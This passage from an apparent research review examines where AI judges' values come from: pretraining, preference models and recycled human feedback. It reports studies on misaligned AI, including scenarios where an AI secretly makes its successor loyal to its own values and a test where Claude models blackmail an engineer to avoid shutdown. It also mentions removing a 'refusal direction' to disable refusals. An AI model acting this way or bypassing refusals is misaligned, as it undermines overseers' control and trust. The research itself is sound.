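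A prompt can change this, because the probability of an answer depends on the text before it. Li and colleagues tested their reward with instructions for different fields. It picked the preferred academic answer 76.9% of the time with an instruction suited to academic questions, but only 30.4% of the time with one suited to entertainment. A constitution in the prompt could presumably steer the reward similarly.

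The method averaged 70.2% on RM-Bench, a test of preference models. That is about the same as the best trained preference model in the comparison and well above other methods that needed no training. It scored 91.2% on the safety questions. But the tests used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had already been through post-training, so the safety score is poor evidence of what a model learns from pretraining alone.

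Li and colleagues also prove that reinforcement learning with this reward has a better guarantee than imitation, because their upper limit on the error grows in proportion to the response's length, while the limit for imitation grows with the square of the length. The proof assumes that the training text comes from an expert optimising one true reward. This assumption fits poorly with a corpus in which some people explain how to secure a network and others explain how to break into it. Repeating the procedure brings no further gain, because the trained model is already optimal for the reward that would be extracted from it.

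### The bias towards trivial text

Rewarding a model for probable text discourages variety. Suppose a model gives three possible next words probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%. Their rewards are the logarithms of these probabilities, about −0.69, −1.20 and −1.61. A policy that picks the words in those proportions gets −1.03 on average, while one that always picks the first word gets −0.69. In *Triviality Corrected Endogenous Reward*, Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026) prove generally that, at each step, the reward is highest for a policy that always picks the most likely token. They call this effect "triviality bias".

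They also looked for it in 10,000 pieces of writing, using three AI judges to identify the outstanding sentences. These had an average reward of −1.11, slightly below the −1.08 for ordinary sentences. *LC-ERD* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem in reasoning, where a reward based on likelihood can favour a familiar-looking step over a valid one.

The reward can still be useful despite this bias. In Wang and colleagues' main experiment, training on it improved eight of nine writing scores compared with fine-tuning alone. The reward came from a model they had already fine-tuned on good writing, so text to which the model assigned high probability was often decent.

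Sun and van der Schaar (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, describe the reward as the missing part of text generation, which developers have to build from data. This is compatible with Li and colleagues' view because the two concern different rewards. The logits contain a reward for writing as people in the corpus wrote, but someone still has to judge whether an answer is good.

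Wang and colleagues' remedy fits this view. They added a bonus for words to which the fine-tuned model assigns a higher probability than the original model does, and reduced the bonus for words that were already very probable. Outstanding sentences then scored higher than ordinary ones (−0.80 versus −0.93). But the bonus depends on the difference between the two models, which came from fine-tuning on writing that somebody had selected for its quality.

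## Evidence that AI judges inherit values from pretraining

If a judge gets its norms from its pretraining corpus, two judges built on different base models should sometimes disagree even when they are otherwise identical. Christian and colleagues tested this on preference models, which are easier to compare than prompted judges because they give every answer a score.

Developers usually build a preference model by taking an existing language model, changing it to output a score instead of the next token, and training it on comparisons. The model begins that training with whatever it had already learned about freedom, love or theft.

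### "Freedom" and "Love"

Christian and colleagues chose ten preference models that ranked highly on RewardBench, six built on Meta's Llama 3 models and four on Google's Gemma 2. Several of the same researchers had already given such models the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had them score every token in the vocabulary as an answer. One developer had trained two of these models on the same comparisons, one starting from Llama 3 and the other from Gemma 2. The Gemma-based model gave its highest scores to versions of "Love", and the Llama-based one to versions of "Freedom".

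For the new study, the researchers wrote 54 variants of the question, half about the best thing and half about the worst. Scoring every token on all 54 would have taken too much computation, so they scored only words from two dictionaries that psychologists developed for analysing text. One dictionary covers "agency" (success, ability, freedom) and "communion" (love, family, friendship). The other covers moral themes such as care, fairness and authority.

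On the positive questions, Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. On the negative questions, both differences reversed. A model that gave certain words high scores regardless of the question would not show this reversal. The differences were medium-sized, about 0.4 standard deviations.

On average, both the Llama-based and the Gemma-based models had more communion words than agency words among their ten highest-scoring tokens, so it would be an exaggeration to associate Llama with freedom and Gemma with love. The Llama-based models averaged 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words, while the Gemma-based models averaged 5 and 0.

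The results for moral themes were also less clear. Llama-based models ranked authority words higher than Gemma-based models did, both as the greatest thing and as the worst, so the difference probably doesn't reflect a moral preference.

### Tracing the difference to the base models

Christian and colleagues then recorded the probabilities that the underlying language models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, gave to 82 agency and communion nouns as answers to the same questions. The pretrained versions and the companies' instruction-tuned versions both showed the same split as the preference models, so the difference existed before either company post-trained its model.

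The researchers also searched for the largest differences between the two families without choosing words in advance. They reversed the formula that Young's theory relies on, using the probabilities before and after training to calculate which scores would have produced the change. Neither family came from the other, but the same calculation gives the scores that would turn Gemma into Llama. If Gemma gives a token probability *p* and Llama gives it *q*, the score is proportional to log *q* − log *p*.

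This formula produces very large scores for tokens that neither model would ever write. If *p* is one in a billion and *q* is one in a million, the difference is 6.9. For a word that goes from 10% to 50%, it is only 1.6. The researchers therefore weighted the difference by the average of the two probabilities:

score = ½(p + q) × (log q − log p).

The junk token now scores about 0.000003 and the real word scores 0.48. The researchers checked the measure by training a copy of Gemma to answer with ten words such as "obedience" and "duty", and the measure identified the added words.

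Among the 85,517 tokens compared for Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B, "Freedom" had the highest score and "Love" had the second lowest, above only a formatting token. "Freedom" also scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of larger and smaller models from the two families, and the gap generally grew with model size. These comparisons used instruction-tuned models, so the companies' post-training may have contributed to the gap.

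### How far preference labels remove it

The models on RewardBench differed in more than their base model. For example, three of the four Gemma-based models had 27 billion parameters, while none of the Llama-based models had more than 8 billion. Christian and colleagues therefore trained their own preference models from the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, using the same data and settings for both.

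In training on about 77,000 comparisons, the gap between the Gemma-based and Llama-based models was widest at the start. It narrowed over roughly the first 4,000 of some 9,600 steps, then stayed about the same, so the labels reduced the gap but did not close it. The Gemma-based model came to score "choice" higher and "neighbors" lower, while the Llama-based model came to score "families" higher and "decision" lower.

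The researchers repeated the experiment with between 13,000 and 106,000 comparisons from a second dataset. More data helped, and roughly 100,000 comparisons seemed necessary to mitigate the difference between Gemma and Llama. A preference model built on Alibaba's Qwen2.5-3B favoured communion even more strongly than the Gemma-based one, and it still differed from the other two when trained on 106,000 comparisons.

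Two models that other developers had trained on more than 630,000 comparisons also differed markedly. Their training method is designed to preserve some of the original language model's abilities, and it may have preserved that model's values too.

The figure of 100,000 comes from two small models and one pair of values, so it isn't a general threshold. Anthropic's 2022 hybrid preference model learned from about 318,000 comparisons, but that doesn't show that the base model's influence had disappeared. Anthropic used only its own pretrained models, so the experiment couldn't show whether a different model family would have produced different results.

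Christian and colleagues cite similar findings by Murthy and others, who tracked how language models trade off values during RLHF. Differences between base models were again largest at the start, then shrank but didn't disappear.

One-word answers are a limitation. Earlier tests with answers of several tokens showed similar patterns, but a model's preference for "Freedom" over "Love" is weak evidence of how it would compare two replies about a neighbour's wifi. The controlled runs also covered only agency and communion, and a developer might need more labels to even out many values at once.

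### What this implies for a prompted judge

In constitutional AI, the result applies most directly to the preference model, which learns from the judge's verdicts and in 2022 also started from a pretrained language model. Even if the judge had no slant, values inherited from pretraining could affect how the preference model scores answers unlike any in the comparisons.

The result is only indirect evidence about the judge itself. No labels had reduced any slant that pretraining left in the plain judge of 2022, which suggests that pretraining influenced it more than Christian and colleagues found in fully trained preference models. But the judge's prompt may have counteracted some of the slant. For example, a principle that asks for the most caring answer might lead Llama and Gemma judges to the same verdict.

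A direct test would be to give the same principles and pairs of answers to plain judges built on several base models, and count how often their verdicts differ. This applies the replacement version of the removal test to pretraining. The judges would probably disagree little about the wifi case. They might disagree more under a principle based on what a "wise" person would say, because they would have to decide what wisdom involves.

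### Claude and the World Values Survey

The World Values Survey asks people in many countries the same questions about religion, family, politics and morality. In *Does Claude's Constitution Have a Culture?*, Pourdavood (2026) used the survey to examine a finished assistant, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 from 2025. Pourdavood chose 55 questions on which countries disagree strongly, asked Claude each one five times, and compared its answers with data from 90 countries.

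Claude's answers correlated most closely with those of Germany (0.86), the Netherlands and New Zealand. The United States came 14th at 0.77, and Libya had the lowest correlation at 0.28.

Pourdavood also reports that on 31 of 47 questions Claude's answers fell outside the range of national averages. When asked how justifiable homosexuality is, for example, Claude chose 10 out of 10, while the highest national average was 9.02. But this compares a single respondent with averages. Many people would answer 10, but a country could average 10 only if everyone did. On a question about having drug addicts as neighbours, the only possible answers were 1 and 2, and the national averages ran from 1.01 to 1.64, so either answer would have fallen outside the range. Pourdavood acknowledges that the ends of the scales may exaggerate how extreme Claude appears.

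The second part of the study is closer to ordinary use. Pourdavood rewrote the questions as requests for advice, such as one from a parent whose son has just come out as gay, and added a sentence saying that the user was writing from one of 12 countries. Naming the country made no difference to the position behind the advice in three quarters of the cases that Pourdavood could compare with survey data. When the position changed, it moved towards the country's values 60% of the time. Claude also scored the advice, though a person who checked 40 replies mostly agreed with its scores. A fuller description of the user's circumstances might have had more effect than one sentence about location.

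The design can't separate the constitution's influence from that of pretraining. Pourdavood removed the system prompt, the instructions placed before the conversation, and found that Claude refused more often but gave nearly the same answers when it did reply. This shows that those instructions had not produced the values. But removing them doesn't remove the constitution's influence, because the constitution had already affected the model's weights during training. The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 gave very similar answers, but Anthropic trained both models, probably on much of the same text and with similar methods.

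To separate the two influences, a researcher would need to ask Claude's base model the questions or train that base model under a different constitution. Outsiders can do neither, because Anthropic doesn't release its base models. Pourdavood accepts that the study can't distinguish the effects of pretraining, human feedback and the constitution, although its abstract mostly emphasizes the constitution.

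Earlier studies that Pourdavood cites found that GPT models also resembled Western countries in their values. OpenAI had aligned those models mainly with human feedback, so a model can have a broadly Western profile without a constitution. The resemblance could come from English-language pretraining text or from the opinions of the people who labelled the responses.

### Changing what a model reads

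Researchers can test the influence of pretraining more directly by changing the corpus. In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (2023), Korbak and others built human preferences into pretraining. Christian and colleagues cite this early experiment as evidence that including preferences during pretraining can work better than adding them afterwards.

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) studied the narrower influence of text about AI. A model trained on many stories about treacherous machines might predict that an AI assistant will be treacherous, and then behave that way when a developer trains it to be an assistant.

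The researchers compared four models with 6.9 billion parameters, each trained on about 550 billion tokens. The first was trained on ordinary text, mostly from the web. For the second, they replaced about 9% of the pretraining data to remove most discussion of AI. The other two were trained on the ordinary text plus synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which AIs faced high-stakes situations and behaved badly for one model and well for the other. Each training run took the equivalent of about 20,000 hours on one advanced chip, which helps explain why such experiments are rare.

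The models then chose between two actions in thousands of short scenarios. In one, an AI designing its successor can make it either faithful to the developers' specification or secretly loyal to the AI's own values. The table gives the share of choices that were misaligned, meaning against the developers' intentions.

| What the model read | Scenarios with matching documents | Scenarios without |
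|---|---:|---:|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AIs added | 9% | 6% |

The last column is more informative because it covers scenarios for which the researchers generated no documents. Misaligned choices in those scenarios still fell from 40% to 6%. The researchers generated thousands of documents for each scenario in the other column, which is close to training the model on the test.

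The result most relevant to inherited judgment is that removing text about AI also reduced misaligned choices. Most of the removed text was ordinary writing that wasn't produced to train an assistant. The synthetic documents are closer to steering text because language models wrote them to the researchers' specification. The scenarios measured how a model predicts an AI assistant will act, whereas a judge compares other models' answers. The experiment therefore shows that pretraining text can affect values, but not how much it affects verdicts.

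### Which effects survive later training

Tice and colleagues gave all four models the same post-training, which included examples of safe behaviour, then tested them with a prompt asking for a helpful, honest and harmless assistant. The model whose base-model training included documents about well-behaved AIs made misaligned choices 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the one trained on ordinary text. Adding the documents only in the last 1% of base-model training produced most of the benefit.

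Unexpectedly, the model trained on documents about badly behaved AIs made fewer misaligned choices after post-training than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that learning about bad behaviour early may make it easier to target in post-training. If so, a text's effect on a model can depend on how the developer trains the model later.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes a larger and mostly unsuccessful test of the same idea. Midtraining is further training on documents, between the main part of pretraining and post-training. The researchers trained a model about the size of o4-mini, a 2025 reasoning model, on roughly 230,000 documents about either well-behaved or badly behaved AIs. They then trained it to reason about mathematics, code and similar tasks, without any safety training.

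On the multiple-choice scenarios, the model trained on documents about well-behaved AIs still did best, but the differences were smaller, and they mostly disappeared in more realistic tests. In conversation, the models trained on either kind of document had similar results on most tests, and both did at least as well as the model trained on neither. On one test, the model trained on documents about badly behaved AIs did better than the one trained on documents about well-behaved AIs. On agentic tasks, the three models had similar average scores. OpenAI suggests that the documents may have helped by making alignment a more prominent topic, regardless of how the AIs in them behaved.

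Anthropic had more success in *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), which trained models on documents about Claude's constitution and on stories about AIs that behave admirably. In a fictional scenario where an AI can blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down, the training reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, even though the stories weren't about blackmail.

In a separate set of runs, the improvement from constitutional documents lasted through reinforcement learning, and the models continued to improve. But this reinforcement learning trained the models to be harmless, so it pushed in the same direction as the documents, while OpenAI's later training focused on solving problems. That difference may explain much of the disagreement between the results, although the companies also used different documents, models and tests.

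Kutasov and colleagues think Claude 4 models blackmailed people because their safety training consisted mostly of ordinary conversations, so in quite different situations the models relied on what pretraining had taught them about AIs in dramatic stories. In a related test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude, which fits this explanation.

The preference model seems to have had a similar gap. Using its scores to select good training examples worked even less well than having a prompted language model check whether the assistant had behaved acceptably. The researchers believe the preference model was poor at judging what was appropriate in such situations. This suggests that a constitutional judge's inherited values may matter most in cases unlike those its post-training covered.

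Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, studied compassion for animals partly because developers don't usually train for it, which may make it easier to study. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on about 3,000 synthetic documents that associated a helpful AI assistant with concern for sentient beings. The documents included no instruction to care about animals. On a test of 26 questions, the model scored 77%, compared with 40% for a model trained on questions and answers with similar content.

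The comparison gave the documents an advantage, because they contained about 5.1 million tokens of relevant training text and the answers only about 0.2 million. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite wrote the documents and also graded the test, so it may have favoured its own way of discussing animals.

The advantage disappeared after the researchers trained the models on 5,000 unrelated examples of following instructions. Brazilek and Tidmarsh report this loss in their abstract and conclude that such values may need to be preserved deliberately, yet they also list survival through later fine-tuning among the paper's contributions.

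Ordinary norms from pretraining may be less fragile. Five million tokens is tiny next to the trillions in a modern pretraining corpus, and objections to theft and cruelty appear throughout that corpus, in novels, news reports, court judgments and arguments between strangers. These experiments added a small amount of text late in training, so they may be better evidence of how easily a developer can change some of a model's values than of how firmly pretraining established the rest.

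### Values that change in post-training

The Allen Institute for AI published versions of its open model family, Olmo 3, from every stage of training, which lets researchers compare the model's values across stages. Researchers asked successive versions of the 7-billion-parameter model 43,960 questions, each involving an implicit choice between two values, such as a user's enjoyment and caution about harm. A language model judged the answers, and the researchers used the results to rank 265 values at each stage.

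The ranking changed considerably during supervised training on instructions and again during preference training, which for Olmo used comparisons directly, without a separate preference model. It changed much less during the final reinforcement learning, which rewarded only answers that a program could check. Supervised training, which included safety examples, made the model more cautious. Preference training then partly reversed this, even though the developer had selected the comparisons carefully.

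These changes may be less varied than a list of 265 values suggests. For many of the values linked to safety, refusing best expressed the value, so a model that became more willing to refuse would score higher on all of them at once. The values still tended to move together when the researchers rewrote the questions to avoid refusals, so much of what changed may have been a general level of caution.

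It is also hard to attribute each change to one stage, since each stage starts from the model that earlier stages produced. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) addresses this by comparing five training sequences built from supervised training, preference training and reinforcement learning, some with the last two in opposite orders. The researchers generally used balanced data before the final stage. In most cases, the models entered that stage without a strong preference, so any slant from pretraining on those questions was weak or fairly easy to even out.

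Liu and colleagues found that post-training on 4,000 comparisons selected for a single value consistently moved models towards that value.

This is compatible with what Christian and colleagues found. Suppose two preference models start with scores of 70 and 30 for some value, and training on the same comparisons moves them to 60 and 45. Both scores have changed substantially, but they still differ by 15 points because the models started at different scores. Pretraining can therefore influence a model's final values without fully determining them.

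The Olmo measurements also concern how a model answers requests, not how it judges answers. The base version often complied with harmful requests, but a base model can do that and still tell which of two answers is more harmful. A large change in Olmo's behaviour during post-training could therefore have left its concept of harm, which a constitutional judge relies on, mostly as pretraining formed it.

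## Human feedback that returns through other models' outputs

The plain judge in the 2022 constitutional AI work was a base model, but many developers who use AI feedback ask a commercial assistant which of two answers is better and train on its choices. Wen and colleagues describe commercial models as "heavily post-trained on human labels", so these models' choices may reflect the judgment of people who worked for another company, years earlier, on different questions.

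### One label's path through GPT-4

Lambert calls UltraFeedback the first prominent preference dataset with AI labels. To build it, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) took 63,967 instructions from six public datasets and had each one answered by four models drawn at random from a pool of 17. GPT-4 received all four answers at once and scored each from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. It used a written standard for each of these qualities and gave a reason for each score. The scores produced about 340,000 pairs in which one answer scored higher than the other.

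Suppose that before GPT-4's release, one of OpenAI's crowdworkers compared two replies to a user who had asked when a small museum opens. One reply gave invented hours, and the other was "I don't know." The worker picked the second. OpenAI's preference model was trained on this label and many others, and learned to score such replies a little higher. GPT-4 then learned to give replies that scored well. Later, Cui and colleagues had GPT-4 rate four answers to a question about, say, a shop's prices. For honesty, GPT-4 gave a 2 to the answer with invented prices and a 5 to an answer of "I don't know." Developers who had never seen the worker's label then trained a new assistant on these scores, and it learned to admit when it didn't know something.

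The label's influence becomes impossible to isolate at the scoring step. The written standard also included honesty, and GPT-4's pretraining text contained plenty of complaints about made-up facts. GPT-4 might have given the same scores without the worker's label, or without any human labels. Only OpenAI could find out, by training another GPT-4 without them.

None of the four standards is about harm. If a user asked how to get into a neighbour's wifi, the standards' names would give GPT-4 no reason to mark down the answer that recommended the hacking app. Any penalty would probably have to come from GPT-4's own training, so the human labels in that training could matter more here than under a constitution that mentions harm.

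Cui and colleagues trained a preference model on GPT-4's scores alone and tested it on four sets of human preferences. Its choices matched people's 66.8% of the time. Adding three datasets of human preferences to the training mixture raised this to 71.0%, but almost all of the gain was on test questions from those three datasets. On the fourth, accuracy went from 65.1% to 65.2%. The extra human data seems to have helped the model predict what particular groups of people liked, but to have done little to improve its judgments of answers in general.

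For some judges, the human labels are better documented. In *Aligning Large Language Models from Self-Reference AI Feedback with one General Principle* (2024), researchers at Fudan University and the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory used Llama 2 Chat, Meta's 2023 assistant, as the judge. The written principle could be as short as "best for humanity". The judge first answered the user's question itself, then criticised the other answers using its own as the reference, and finally chose between them. According to Wen and colleagues, Meta had post-trained the Llama 2 chat models on nearly 30,000 human demonstrations and about 3 million human preferences. Listing only the principle as human input would be badly misleading, because the model that wrote the reference answer had been trained on all this human data.

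*Your Weak LLM is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment* (2024) deliberately reuses human feedback by training a weak model on labelled data and then using it to supply preferences for a much larger unlabelled set.

### A judge that had not been through RLHF

The best-known early comparison of AI and human feedback used a judge whose training involved less human feedback. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, a Google study first released in 2023, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024) tested three tasks: summarising Reddit posts, helpful conversation and harmless conversation. For each task, they trained one small assistant on human labels and another on labels from the judge, PaLM 2 Large, then had people rate the results.

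People preferred summaries from the model trained on AI feedback to those from the starting model 71% of the time, compared with 73% for the model trained on human feedback. For helpful conversation, the figures were 63% and 64%. When people compared the two trained models directly, they chose the one trained on AI feedback 50% of the time for summaries and 52% for helpfulness, a statistical tie. For harmlessness, people judged each reply on its own and considered 88% of replies harmless after training on AI feedback, 76% after training on human feedback and 64% from the starting model.

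Google had instruction-tuned the PaLM 2 judges, training them on examples of tasks and good responses, but had not put them through reinforcement learning, so the results can't be due to the judges passing on human preferences learned through RLHF. In this respect, they were closer to the plain judge of 2022 than to GPT-4, though people may have written many of the responses they learned from.

Lee and colleagues also used human labels to choose their prompt. They tried several on three to four thousand examples per task and kept the one whose verdicts agreed best with the labels. The best prompt beat the simplest by only one to three percentage points, but a developer with no human labels could not have followed the procedure exactly.

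The harmlessness result suggests that AI feedback is not just a copy of human labels. Even with the best prompt, the judge agreed with the human harm labels only about 72% of the time, yet the assistant trained on the judge's labels did better than the one trained on the human labels. The human labels came from Anthropic's 2022 red-team data, so they may have been a weak baseline.

Larger judges agreed with people more often. On summaries, agreement was 78.0% for PaLM 2 Large, 73.8% for Small and 62.7% for Extra-Small. People agreed with one another 73% to 77% of the time, but the researchers tested the judges only on cases where the human rater had been confident, so the comparison favors the judges. The finished assistants differed much less. People preferred the assistant's summaries to the starting model's 68% of the time with the Extra-Small judge and 71% with the Large one, a difference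 that was not statistically significant. In a separate experiment on helpfulness, the same model served as the judge and the starting model. It scored answers directly during reinforcement learning, and people preferred the trained assistant 66% of the time.

### Verdicts and demonstrations

By early 2024, developers of open models commonly used two commercial assistants. An older one, such as GPT-3.5, wrote demonstrations for the new model to imitate, and GPT-4 then judged pairs of answers. Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024) suspected in *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models* that the second step helped mainly because GPT-4 was better than the model that wrote the demonstrations.

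"A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models" fine-tuned base models from several families on a fixed set of user requests from ShareGPT, a collection of conversations with ChatGPT. When GPT-3.5 had written the demonstrations, feedback from GPT-4 usually raised a model's win rate by more than ten percentage points. But models trained only to imitate GPT-4's answers, with no feedback, did as well or better. When GPT-4 both wrote the demonstrations and judged the pairs of responses, the feedback added little or nothing. Results with Claude were similar.

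The result is more surprising because the test favoured models trained on feedback. GPT-4 compared the finished models using the same prompt it had used to judge the training pairs, so training on its verdicts had optimised these models for the test.

Sharma and colleagues explain it with a toy problem that has 100 possible answers. The teacher's answers rank around the 80th percentile and the student's around the 40th. Even a perfect judge can only pick the better of two student answers, so if the student never produces an excellent answer, the judge has none to reward. Imitating the teacher works better, even though the teacher's answers aren't perfect.

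An answer written by another model carries far more of that model's habits than its verdict on which of two answers is better. The verdict conveys at most one bit, whereas the answers in UltraFeedback average about 305 tokens, and each token reflects some choice of content, tone or caution. A developer who wants to know how much of GPT-4's human training reached a new model should therefore look first at the text the new model imitated, then at the preference labels.

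Sharma and colleagues limited their claim to AI feedback for instruction-following and warned against extending it to human feedback. Lee and colleagues' experiment is a partial counterexample, because the same model was both judge and starting point, so the judge had no advantage to pass on, and people rated the results. Lambert reports that answers from stronger models have largely replaced human-written ones in supervised training, which is consistent with Sharma and colleagues' view of demonstrations. For preference labels, some later studies got the best results by sending difficult comparisons to people and the rest to AI.

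Several developers have recently used on-policy distillation, in which the new model writes an answer and a stronger model supplies its own probabilities for each token. If human labels helped to train the stronger model, they can affect every token the new model learns from, even though the new model's training data contains no labels.

### Two scores of 65%

Wen and colleagues compared human labels with a commercial assistant's more directly. As a baseline for Internal Coherence Maximization, they had GPT-4o label each Alpaca comparison by majority vote over ten samples, then fine-tuned a Llama base model on the results. The Llama model scored 65.2%, compared with 65.5% when fine-tuned on human labels and 68.0% when fine-tuned on its own labels.

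They suggest that GPT-4o's ability to judge helpfulness and harmlessness may be "bottlenecked by its post-training human data". If so, a developer who pays for GPT-4o's judgments is indirectly using the human labels it was trained on, and the limits of those labels carry over.

The scores alone are weak evidence for this. The test had 933 questions, so the gap between 65.2% and 65.5% is about three questions. Each score has a standard error of about 1.6 points from chance in the choice of questions, so the test could miss a noticeable difference in quality between the two training sets.

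Two models with equal scores can also make different mistakes. If each is right 65% of the time, they might fail on exactly the same questions, but if their errors were unrelated, they would disagree on about 45% of the questions (2 × 0.65 × 0.35). The explanation based on human data predicts a good deal of overlap, but the paper gives only the total scores. Different people labelled Alpaca and OpenAI's data, so for this explanation to hold, GPT-4o would have to share a limit common to human raters in general.

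Noise in the task is another possible reason. *Peering Through Preferences* (2023) found that when raters first score two responses and later rank them, the scores and the ranking disagree for 60% of pairs, for human and AI raters alike. If verdicts depend that much on the format of the question, two quite different judges could both end up in the mid-60s. The 68.0% result shows that 65% was not a hard limit, though it is only slightly higher.

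The results on the other tasks point to a more general explanation. GPT-4o's labels also produced lower scores than the correct ones on maths solutions (75.1% against 78.1%), factual questions (81.9% against 92.0%) and guessing which of two bloggers was a man (77.0% against 80.5%). Human preference data seems unlikely to have held GPT-4o back on the last task, since people are poor at it and OpenAI had little reason to collect labels for it. Llama may learn better from labels that fit its own way of classifying the cases, in which case the score reflects Llama more than GPT-4o's judgment.

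A better test would compare GPT-4o's verdicts with those of its base model on the same pairs and check whether the differences match the preferences of OpenAI's raters. Outsiders can't run this test because OpenAI has released neither the base model nor the raters' labels.

### Judges that favour related models

If assistants pass on their preferences through the text they write, an assistant acting as a judge should favor models trained on its own text. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Preference Leakage*. They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 each answer the same 30,000 prompts, and fine-tuned copies of a base model on each set of answers. The three assistants then judged the resulting models against one another.

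The preference leakage score compares how often a student model wins when its own teacher is the judge with how often it wins when another model is. Suppose GPT-4o's student beats Gemini's in 60% of comparisons when GPT-4o is the judge, but in only 40% when Gemini is. The average is 50%, and GPT-4o's figure is ten points above it, or 20% of the average. The score is the mean of this percentage for the two students, so if Gemini favours its own student equally, the score is 20%.

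For students built on Mistral-7B, GPT-4o and Gemini had an average score of 23.6%, which corresponds to a split of roughly 62 to 38. The score fell as the connection between judge and teacher became looser:

| Connection between the judge and the model that wrote the training text | Leakage score |
|---|---:|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Writer was itself trained on the judge's text, same prompts | 19.3% |
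| Writer was itself trained on the judge's text, new prompts | 22.3% |
| Same company's models, same series | 8.9% |
| Same company's models, different series | 2.8% |

The second and third rows are the most relevant to recycled feedback, because the judge's preferences weakened very little over an extra generation of training. The judge's text trained one model, that model's text trained another, and the judge still favoured the second model's outputs.

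The pairing of GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 scored close to zero. This could mean that neither assistant favoured its student, but two judges with the same preferences would also score zero, since the score reflects only differences between them.

Training on text passed on much more of the preference than training on verdicts. When the researchers used the assistants only to choose between pairs of responses, the score dropped from 23.6% to 5.2%, which supports the point about demonstrations. The same-model case also occurs in constitutional AI. In the chain-of-thought version of the 2022 experiment, the helpful-only model was the judge and had also written the text that the supervised model imitated. Both answers in each pair came from the supervised model, so the judge could not favor its own student over another model's, but it may have preferred whichever answer sounded more like its own writing.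 Crowdworkers rated the finished assistants, which kept this bias out of the final comparison.

Much of the leakage comes from style. In a later run, Li and colleagues had another model rewrite the answers without changing their meaning. Neutralising the style cut the score for GPT-4o and Gemini from 17.5% to 9.0%, and neutralising the format cut it to 9.8%. The judges recognised their own students' answers little better than chance, although a small classifier trained for the task identified which student had written an answer 82.4% of the time. Asking a judge to be impartial is therefore unlikely to help, and it didn't in the researchers' tests. Adjusting the scores with a separate set of examples worked better.

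The study doesn't show where the preferences came from. Human raters probably encouraged some of GPT-4o's style, but pretraining and OpenAI's own demonstrations must have contributed too. Preference leakage is good evidence that evaluative habits pass from one model to another, but only indirect evidence that the influence of human labels does too.

### Assistant text in pretraining corpora

Using a base model as the judge, as Bai and colleagues did in the plain version, avoids feedback from the judge's own post-training, but human feedback can still reach it through other models' outputs in its pretraining text. People have posted huge numbers of ChatGPT's replies online since its release in November 2022. Someone might ask it about a neighbour's wifi, get a polite refusal that human raters helped to shape, and share the exchange on a forum. If another company's crawler collects the page,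 a future base model can learn to predict that refusal before any post-training.

Refusals are a convenient place to look for this feedback in base models. In the 2024 post *Base LLMs refuse too*, researchers gave 100 harmful requests to three base models and counted replies that began with phrases such as "I cannot" or "As an AI". On average, the base models refused 48% of the requests, compared with 90% for their chat versions. Both kinds of model refused 3% of harmless requests.

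Two of the three, Qwen 1.5 and Gemma 2, came out after ChatGPT, and many of their refusals read like a chat model's. The third, LLaMA 1, was trained on data that predates ChatGPT, and it still refused about half of the harmful requests. But its refusals were short and blunt, and some were claims of not understanding the request or not knowing how to help. People often write such things online. Pythia 12B, another model with an older corpus, refused 13% in a check reported in the discussion below the post.

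A base model can learn to refuse without help from ChatGPT, but newer base models seem to have picked up an assistant's way of refusing. The researchers found a similar difference inside the models. They computed a "refusal direction", the average difference between a model's activations on harmful and harmless requests. Removing this direction from Qwen and Gemma almost eliminated their refusals, whether the direction was computed from the base model or the chat version. Removing it from the LLaMA 1 base model didn't work.

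This fits the idea that newer corpora contain assistant text, but the researchers note that LLaMA 1 was also a less capable model. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) confirms that base models have a refusal direction, but finds that post-training changes it and that the base model's direction has only a limited effect in the post-trained model. Pretraining may supply a first version of refusal that post-training then substantially reworks.

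Human feedback can enter pretraining through deliberate data choices as well as through stray transcripts. As commenters on the 2024 post noted, Alibaba's Qwen2 report describes using earlier Qwen models to filter the pretraining data and write some of it, and mixing in instruction data. Google filtered Gemma 2's corpus to reduce unsafe text. When a post-trained model is used to select which pages to keep, the selection affects the next base model even if none of the earlier model's own writing is included.

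Developers can also do this on purpose. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) inserted reflections about safety into pretraining text. Before any fine-tuning, this cut the success rate of one type of attack on the base model from 9.89% to 2.92%, and a variant of the method cut it to 1.01%. The result is still a base model in the ordinary sense, although its developers planned its judgments about safety.

The term "base model" therefore describes a model's stage of training and gives little information about whose judgments are in its corpus. This weakens some of the evidence from label-free training. Wen and colleagues got their best results with Llama 3.1 and Claude 4 Sonnet, whose corpora extend well past ChatGPT's release. They considered contamination, but mainly the possibility that the models had memorised test answers. Their evidence against contamination, such as the base models' near-chance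 scores when simply asked the questions, doesn't rule out that the models learned from assistant transcripts what a helpful and harmless reply looks like.

Older results are less open to this objection. Bai and colleagues published their experiment only weeks after ChatGPT appeared, so their plain judge is very unlikely to have been trained on its replies. Sun and colleagues built Dromedary on LLaMA 1, and Lin and colleagues prompted Llama 2 base models, which have a cutoff of September 2022, into refusing dangerous requests. All of these models showed a usable idea of harm, so assistant text is evidently not necessary for that, though it may partly explain why later models perform better.

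### Corpora from before chat assistants

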